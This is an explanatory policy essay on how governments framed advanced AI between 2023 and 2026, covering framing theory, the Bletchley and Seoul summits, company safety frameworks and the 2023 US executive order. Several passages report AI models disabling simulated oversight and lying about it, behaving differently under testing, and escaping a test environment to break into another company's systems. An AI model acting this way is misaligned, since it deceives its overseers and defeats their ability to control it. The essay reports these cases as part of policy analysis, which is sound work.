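# How governments changed their framing of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

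## What governments can mean by calling AI a risk, an asset or a product

Between 2023 and 2026, governments changed how they described the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems more than once. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traced a wider move among Western governments from talk of danger to talk of prosperity. In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute, according to the legal research group LawAI.

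Communication scholars call choosing such a description "framing". According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a speaker frames an issue by picking out some aspects of it and making them more noticeable. In doing so, the speaker defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgment or recommends a remedy, and often does all four. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its source, judged the rebels guilty of "atheistic aggression", and recommended American support for the other side.

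A government's framing of something is the description that determines which problems and remedies it considers. Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same option as 400 deaths, 22 percent did. Framing can also keep options out of a debate. Entman argues that before the Gulf War of 1991, American elites debated whether to go to war immediately or rely on sanctions, with war likely later, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation. This kind of omission is probably the effect of framing that matters most for AI policy. A ministry that thinks of AI as a growth industry may never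 consider a licensing scheme, because nobody proposes one.

### Frontier models and what can go wrong

In November 2023, the governments that met at Bletchley Park defined frontier AI chiefly as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one.

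Such models can do harm in two main ways. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system, such as using a model to write convincing scam emails. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions and that nobody can easily correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after Bletchley to survey the evidence, classifies misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunction. It also uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

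AI software could act against its makers' intentions because developers train modern models on examples and feedback instead of writing their rules by hand, and a model can pick up a goal that only resembles the intended one. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing system that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call such a system misaligned. In other laboratory tests, language models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

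Some experts think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time could not cause loss of control in the severe sense they use.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for such tests:

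- help to people who want to do harm, for instance with cybercrime or weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of the model's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself.

Tests in the first area are often what the AI Safety Institute called human uplift evaluations, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as an internet search. The British government was cautious about how much such tests could establish. The institute would not certify any system as safe or have any say over releases. Drawing conclusions from these tests has since become harder because models now more often behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluators could therefore miss a dangerous capability.

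### Four framings

Four framings recur in what governments wrote and did about advanced AI in these years. The table sorts them by the questions suggested by Entman's definition of framing.

| Framing | The problem | Who is responsible | The policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-risk | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models, through misuse or through their own behaviour | The developers of those models, with governments checking their work | Pre-deployment evaluation, safety thresholds, at the extreme a pause |
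| Security | Attacks by hostile states and criminals who have AI, and defenders who lack it | The attackers, and the state agencies whose job is to stop them | Secret testing, control over access to models, AI for defence |
| Innovation | Lost growth and lost national advantage | Governments that regulate too much or invest too little | Fewer rules, public money for chips and data centres |
| Product | Defects, harmful outputs and injury to users | The provider | Liability, disclosure, rules on content, incident reports |

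The security framing is easy to confuse with the frontier-risk framing because officials who use either one talk about weapons and cyberattacks. When Britain renamed its institute, ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* listed the new focus as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a human wrongdoer.

In the innovation framing, government itself is often treated as the problem. JD Vance, the US vice-president, took this line in Paris in February 2025 with a remark about "hand-wringing about safety" (reported in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, 2025). Deregulation is only one version of this framing. Reddy's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) describes AI governance as largely industrial policy, which can involve a very active state. Countries other than the great powers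 also use the framing. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African national strategies, found that every country in its sample presented AI primarily as a means of development. Nigeria tied AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda presented itself as a hub for the continent.

The product framing gets more attention in legislatures than at summits. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which Kraus mentions, is an example. It addresses a particular service and a particular kind of user, and makes a company responsible for the interactions between them.

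In practice, institutions mix these framings. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how ideas about AI enter state policy, found that the renamed British institute was working on catastrophic risks from frontier models as well as on bias, misuse and "societal resilience".

The framings can lead a government to respond very differently to the same AI model. Suppose a company has trained a model that can read a program's code, find unreported flaws, and write software to exploit them. This is a small assumption, since Bengio and colleagues cite a competition before 2026 in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The company tells the government that it will release the model in a month.

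Officials focused on frontier risk would ask for a delay so that testers could measure how much the model helps a novice attacker, and whether it would exploit a flaw without being told to. Security officials would ask who else has such a model. They would want early access so that the operators of power grids and banks could repair their systems first, and they might want to keep a few of the flaws secret for their own intelligence services to use. An economics ministry with the innovation framing would see an industry about to ship safer software at lower cost, and would worry that a month's delay might become a year's and let a foreign rival take the market. A consumer regulator would consider a hospital that installs a faulty repair from the model and loses its patient records, and would ask who should pay and whether the provider had warned its customers. All four could accept the same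 test results and still disagree about what to do.

### Product and agent

The model could also use one of those flaws to get out of its test environment during the tests. Something close to this happened in July 2026, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. During an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models got out of the test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That event is hard to describe as misuse, since no outsider was using the models to attack anyone.

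A government that treats AI as a product attributes the system's failures to its maker. If it treats AI as an agent, it regards the system's own behaviour as a possible hazard that someone has to watch and contain, even when no user means harm. Engineers also use "agent" in a weaker sense, for a system that plans ahead, works partly on its own and uses tools such as a web browser. Companies can sell such agents much like other software, so a government paper's use of the word is weak evidence that the government sees AI's own behaviour as a possible hazard.

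Existing law favours the product view. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI systems are not currently legal persons. The duty therefore falls on a company, whatever officials believe about a model's conduct. This makes liability rules poor evidence of which view officials hold, compared with what they test for and what they count as an incident.

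The four framings differ in how they treat human misuse and a model's own behaviour. The frontier-risk framing covers both. Security officials mostly regard AI as a weapon that people use, but they could treat a model that breaks into another company's computers as an intruder. Rules that treat AI as a product can also reach autonomous behaviour through the provider. For example, OpenAI reported the July events to the European Commission's AI Office. The innovation framing gives officials little reason to ask how AI is used or how it behaves, unless an accident frightens customers away.

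Both the frontier-risk and the security framing include misuse, so a government's mention of bioweapons or hacking does not show which one it has adopted. A better test is whether it treats the model's own conduct as a danger. Three months after the renaming, techUK (2025), the British technology industry's trade association, listed keeping AI systems under meaningful human control as part of the institute's work, alongside work on crime and misuse. This suggests that the agent view continued after the renaming.

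### Four kinds of evidence

A government's words, including speeches, declarations and the names of institutions, are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. Kraus noticed that the 2025 statement on AI by the G7 group of rich democracies does not contain the word "safety". That is a change of tone from 2023, when the group drew up a code of conduct full of risk measures. But Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, and civil servants are free to carry on as before.

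Institutional mandates are harder to change. A mandate sets out what a body must do, what powers it has and who it answers to. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to do research and testing, and gave it no regulatory power.

 

The science department created the AI Security Institute, but the government's page for the institute now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

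Money and staff show how committed a government is to its stated position. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. The Paris summit of 2025 ended with twelve-figure AI investments, according to Kraus. The gap gives a sense of scale, though the sums are not strictly comparable because the first funded a public body and the second an industry.

Legal duties bind companies even after ministers lose interest in the subject. The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it did not make that responsibility a legal duty. The European Commission's proposed AI liability directive had not become law either, so withdrawing it in 2025 relieved nobody of an existing duty, though the withdrawal may look like a retreat from the product framing.

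A government can change how it talks about AI without changing what it does. After its renaming, the AI Security Institute still listed among its research areas alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control, and the ability of systems to copy themselves or evade oversight. A government can also quietly cut a budget while keeping its language the same.

### The public debate of early 2023

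OpenAI released ChatGPT, free of charge, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. Politicians who had never thought about language models could now try one themselves. Companies moved quickly too, with Google's management declaring a "code red" and Microsoft investing $10 billion in OpenAI.

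On 22 March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. People remember the letter for the pause and for its question about "loss of control of our civilization", which put it in the frontier-risk framing. But the signatories also wanted auditing, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI, measures that would suit a product regulator.

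The second public statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May, was a single sentence rather than hundreds of words of argument: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem and ranks it but assigns no blame and recommends no particular treatment, which may be why people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it.

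That left governments to fill in the rest, and advocates were ready to help. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht recalls that safety advocates in 2023 were framing the issue on "a blank piece of paper", and that the way to persuade conservatives was to talk about national security. The security framing therefore came partly from people who worried first about frontier risk. By November the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was calling ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

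## The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023 the British government set out five objectives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), four concerned understanding and reducing the risks of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how developing AI safely would let people around the world benefit from it.

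Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the reasons for the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), a week before it opened. He said that only the companies building the models were testing their safety, and that those companies were competing to build the best models quickest. He argued that only governments could properly assess threats to national security, and that governments did not yet share an understanding of the risks. He also expected that a country known for safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

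### The discussion paper and Sunak's speech

On 25 October the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the delegates, and noted that it was not government policy. *Frontier AI* sorted the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms were familiar ones, such as false information, lost jobs and biased decisions. Misuse included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to the paper, because the models of the day often made things up, they gave attackers limited help. It added that no study had yet checked whether a model helped more with weapons than an ordinary web search did.

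The discussion of loss of control was the paper's most unusual part for a government publication of the time. It described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. Or a system might itself act to gain influence and reduce human control. It might do so because a malicious person instructed it to, or because of goals it had picked up by accident in training. It would also need the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The paper reported early signs of relevant abilities, such as keeping up a lie in simple deception games, but judged that no existing system had enough of them to pose a significant risk. It also noted that many experts thought the whole scenario very unlikely.

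This is the agent view of AI, set out in some detail, but a reader could come away from the paper with almost any of the four framings. The officials connected the agent view to everyday harms by suggesting that a biased model is a kind of alignment problem, since it behaves in a way its developers did not intend, and by counting medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients as misaligned systems already in use. They also wrote that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, which is the innovation framing.

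Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October was similarly mixed. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that criminals could use it for fraud and cyberattacks. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he added, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction from that May, then told the public that this was nothing to lose sleep over. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be very serious even if the chance was disputed and might be small, and because the developers themselves were giving the warning.

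Sunak's remedy was testing, and he ruled out a rush to regulate. He said that his government had a presumption in favour of innovation as a matter of principle, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He instead announced the AI Safety Institute, which he thought Britain was well placed to create because the leading companies had given the country privileged access to their models. He described the £100 million for the safety taskforce as more than any other country had spent on AI safety, but he also cited almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and another £100 million to speed up the use of AI in treating disease. Those budgets covered different purposes and probably different periods, but the spending alone suggested that Britain saw AI mainly as an opportunity.

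Sunak also defended inviting China, arguing that a serious strategy required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The Bletchley Park summit brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration came out on the first day.

The Bletchley Declaration defines the frontier a little more widely than the discussion paper does. The paper left out powerful systems built for a single kind of task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The declaration covers general-purpose models and also some "specific narrow AI", where its capabilities could cause harm and at least equal those of the most advanced models. This matters for biology, where a specialised design tool might be more dangerous than a chatbot.

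The governments then warned of both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a cautious phrase for loss of control. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their strongest warning was of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence, both of which Sunak had brought up a week earlier.

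The governments said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a special responsibility for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. The governments also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open, in ways that suited the context, about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

Much of the declaration is about subjects other than frontier AI. It opens with AI's opportunities. Before discussing frontier AI, the governments list housing, employment, education, health and justice as areas where AI is already in use and already poses risks, and they call fairness, bias, privacy and transparency "critically important". They promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also say countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A minister from a country with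 no frontier developer could sign because of the development passages, and one who disliked regulation could point to the sentence on innovation.

The declaration imposed no legal obligations. In it, the governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", and they allow for policies to differ according to national circumstances and law. It contains no penalties, inspections or deadlines, only a hope of meeting again in 2024. This probably made it easier for 28 countries and the European Union to endorse the text, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration is good evidence that rival governments were willing to describe a model's own behaviour as a possible source of catastrophe, though it gives little reason to think any of them meant to act on that risk.

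On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading developers agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. But the countries committed themselves only "depending on their circumstances", and the companies promised to support independent testing but did not commit to waiting for the results. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed to such testing had not yet given the British institute the promised access.

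Some participants wanted to go much further. They suggested that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, with each model having to pass through "gates" before release. Others proposed that governments test models early in training, or that AI used in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch. Several thought that voluntary promises would eventually need to be backed by law. The British chair recorded these ideas as topics for later summits. The proposals would have created a regulatory system based on the frontier-risk framing, something like the licensing of medicines, but the governments at Bletchley adopted none of them.

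### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be a report. Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments an agreed account of climate science. The summit settled on a somewhat different arrangement, in which the British science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a group of academics who would write the report, advised by a panel of representatives from the participating countries.

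The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers there looked forward to a final version before the next summit, in France, and resolved to support further reports. The latest edition, by Bengio and colleagues, appeared in February 2026, more than two years after the report was commissioned and well after several of the sponsoring governments had changed their tone. It still covers loss of control alongside misuse, so governments have kept receiving an assessment of frontier risk, regardless of their public statements.

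### The complaint about speculative dangers

Critics objected to the summit's priorities before it began. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts thought the government was focusing too much on catastrophic but speculative risks and too little on harm AI was already doing. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that forecasts about future AI depend on extrapolation, which is a very inexact process. Some attendees at the summit argued that AI's effects on democracy, human rights and equality might themselves be the urgent threat.

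The organisers replied that the two concerns were compatible. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported agreement that current harms deserved the same energy and urgency as risks from frontier AI. In support, it could cite the opening of the declaration and the new institute's remit, which included bias and misinformation.

That reply fairly describes what the governments wrote, but is weaker on what they set up. The testing plan and the scientific report were both about frontier AI. For present harms, the chair's summary mostly welcomed work elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on a human rights treaty and the G7's projects on disinformation. The main exception was an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, whose partners included Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation. A defender of the summit could answer that this division of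 labour was sensible, because bias and privacy already had laws and regulators while loss of control had neither, but the summit still offered nothing new to someone denied a job by a faulty algorithm.

### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. The new name, the AI Seoul Summit, left out the word "safety", and the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, the signatories, mostly rich democracies, supported creating more AI safety institutes and a network to connect them. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries, along with the EU, signed a longer statement.

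China signed neither of the Seoul texts. It did not rule out taking part in future, and it signed the text of the next summit, in Paris, according to the history of British AI policy in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Brazil and Ireland, which had also been at Bletchley, were missing from the ministers' list too, while Mexico and New Zealand were new to it.

The Bletchley Declaration had already included paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity, but in Seoul they became headings equal in rank to safety. Under innovation, the ministers wrote about investment, access to computing for small companies, and AI in manufacturing and finance. Under inclusivity, they wrote about education and the needs of developing countries. The headings alone give the impression that governments had begun to move away from frontier risk.

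The section on safety suggests otherwise, because it is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers named two kinds of severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. A propensity is a tendency of the model itself, not just an ability that a person might exploit, so the ministers were treating the model's own conduct as something to measure. They also recognised that governments had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, but only models that are commercially or publicly available, which excludes military systems and arguably models that a company uses only in-house.

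The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later surveyed experts and consulted the public on the question, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In the meantime, the companies committed to setting thresholds themselves.

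### How the Frontier AI Safety Commitments work

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the summit in France. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks a company to do the following:

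1. Set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples.
2. Assess each model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and keep track of how close the model is to a threshold.
3. Say in advance which measures would keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
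4. Continue only if the risk that remains after those measures is below the threshold. If no measures can achieve that, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable an untrained person to make a nerve agent. It tests the model during training and finds that volunteers using it are close to being able to make one. The company then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, tightens security around the weights and tests again. If determined testers can still extract the recipe, the company has promised not to release the model. If the danger is that someone will steal the weights, it may have to stop training as well.

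The remaining commitments concern accountability. A company has to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on its progress, and explain how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The company itself chooses the threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It also runs the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

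Nine of the original sixteen companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai made a more detailed promise in Seoul than the Chinese government did. Others joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to twenty.

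### What the companies did

The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. By November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese ones.

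Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each one against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so low scores against that standard are not surprising. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so better frameworks were possible. The procedure in the Seoul commitments depends on a clear threshold, yet no company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, most companies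 described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take.

Those scores apply to documents, and companies' conduct could be better or worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent checks because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework.

The promise to stop came under pressure in 2026. Anthropic had published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before either summit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid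 slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were racing ahead. British officials had warned in their 2023 discussion paper that competition could make it hard for any one developer to commit to strict standards.

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment is debatable. The signatories agreed not to develop a model if they could not bring its risks below their thresholds. But they also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. It is still a bad sign for a voluntary system that the company with the highest-scoring framework withdrew the clearest version of the system's central promise within two years of Seoul.

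Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force, which the summits did not. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Such a rule could discourage specific promises, because it is hard to prove a violation by a company that has said only that it "may consider" a pause. Britain has continued to rely on voluntary pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed ten principles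 for responsible development in December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III.

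## The 2023 United States executive order, its revocation and the policy of 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given the president that power, and any later president can revoke it. Biden used an existing law to require developers of the most capable models to report to the Department of Commerce, whereas the promises companies made at Bletchley and Seoul were voluntary.

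The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), takes up 36 pages of the government's official journal. The duties on developers take up about one page, and most of the rest assigns tasks to federal agencies on subjects from visas to DNA synthesis.

### Which models the order covered

The order applied to what Biden's officials called "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general-purpose model, and "dual-use" is an arms-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

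The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

The weapons and hacking examples describe misuse. The clause on human control could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities, but the more natural reading is that the model itself evades control. Two other passages support this reading. One defines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. In another, the government asks companies about the possibility of self-replication. The agent view of AI was therefore present in an American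 legal text before the Bletchley Declaration came out, though only as one example in a definition that helped decide who had to file reports.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. This was presumably because users can get around refusals, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can remove the refusals with further training.

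### What developers had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets presidents direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to demand information from companies. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to develop one. Each company had to report:

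- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how it guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing "real or virtual events", and self-replication. This interim rule covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for self-replication apparently had nothing to report about it.

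The order did not require developers to get a licence or other approval to train or release a model. Commerce could not use the reporting rules to delay or block a release, however alarming the test results were, though officials who read the reports could have warned other agencies or privately pressed the company. These requirements were much weaker than the proposal at Bletchley that developers should have to prove a model safe before each stage of its release.

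A model's capabilities are hard to know before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in, since a company can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations a training run will need. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but the reason is probably that a specialised biological model can be small and still help someone design a pathogen. No publicly known model had crossed the general threshold when Biden signed the order, so that threshold was meant for future models.

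Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. The requirement applied to clusters housed in one data centre, with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

In the order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He cited a national emergency over hacking. The legal powers in this part of the order therefore came from defence and emergency law, even where the worry was a model's own behaviour.

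### A developer with a large model

A hypothetical American company plans in mid-2024 to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. If this one averages 40 percent of it, the training takes about 58 days.

The company's planned run is twice the general threshold, so it has to tell Commerce about the run and its security measures before training begins. If it owns the cluster, it may have to report that too. After training, it reports who holds the weights. Its red team finds that the model can write working attacks on common office software, so the company trains the model to refuse such requests and reports the finding and the fix. It is allowed to release the model the next day.

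Now suppose the same company starts the same project in February 2025, after the revocation. The order no longer requires it to tell Commerce anything when it trains, tests or releases the model. It may still choose to let government scientists test the model. If the company is large enough, it would also have to publish a safety framework from January 2026, but under California's law rather than a federal one.

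If the company had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the model would have fallen below the threshold and the 2023 order's interim rule would not have applied to it. A biology laboratory that trained a model on viral genomes with 5 × 10^23 operations, a four-hundredth of the computing power in the first example, would have had to report.

### Workers, civil rights and consumers

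In the order's opening, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, put people out of work, reduce competition, and endanger national security. He did not mention catastrophe there. The order then lists eight principles, beginning with safety and security.

Several of the other principles concern people who encounter AI at work, in shops or in hospitals. On labour, Biden wanted workers to have a say in how employers adopt AI, including through collective bargaining, and warned against undue surveillance and worse jobs. On civil rights, he wrote that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and called for technical evaluations, oversight and "rigorous regulation". The consumer principle is close to a pure statement of the product framing. It concerns Americans who "use, interact with, or purchase AI"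 and states that a new technology does not excuse an organisation from its legal obligations. The federal government would enforce existing consumer law and add safeguards where necessary.

These passages mostly directed agencies to use powers they already had. They still mattered politically because they gave opponents several reasons to dislike the order. Someone indifferent to bioweapons tests might object strongly to a federal programme on equity.

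The order also framed AI as a source of innovation. Biden told officials to speed up visas for AI researchers and to make it easier for small companies to compete. Security agencies were to run pilot projects using AI to find flaws in government software. To guard against biological weapons without relying on AI companies, the order directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

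### The threshold three years later

Evidence published in December 2026 suggests that the 10^26 threshold would have missed some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Under the interim rule, Anthropic would not have had to report those models' test results.

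The finding covers most of the models but allows exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. The post itself says Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic moved most of the work into a stage it did not count.

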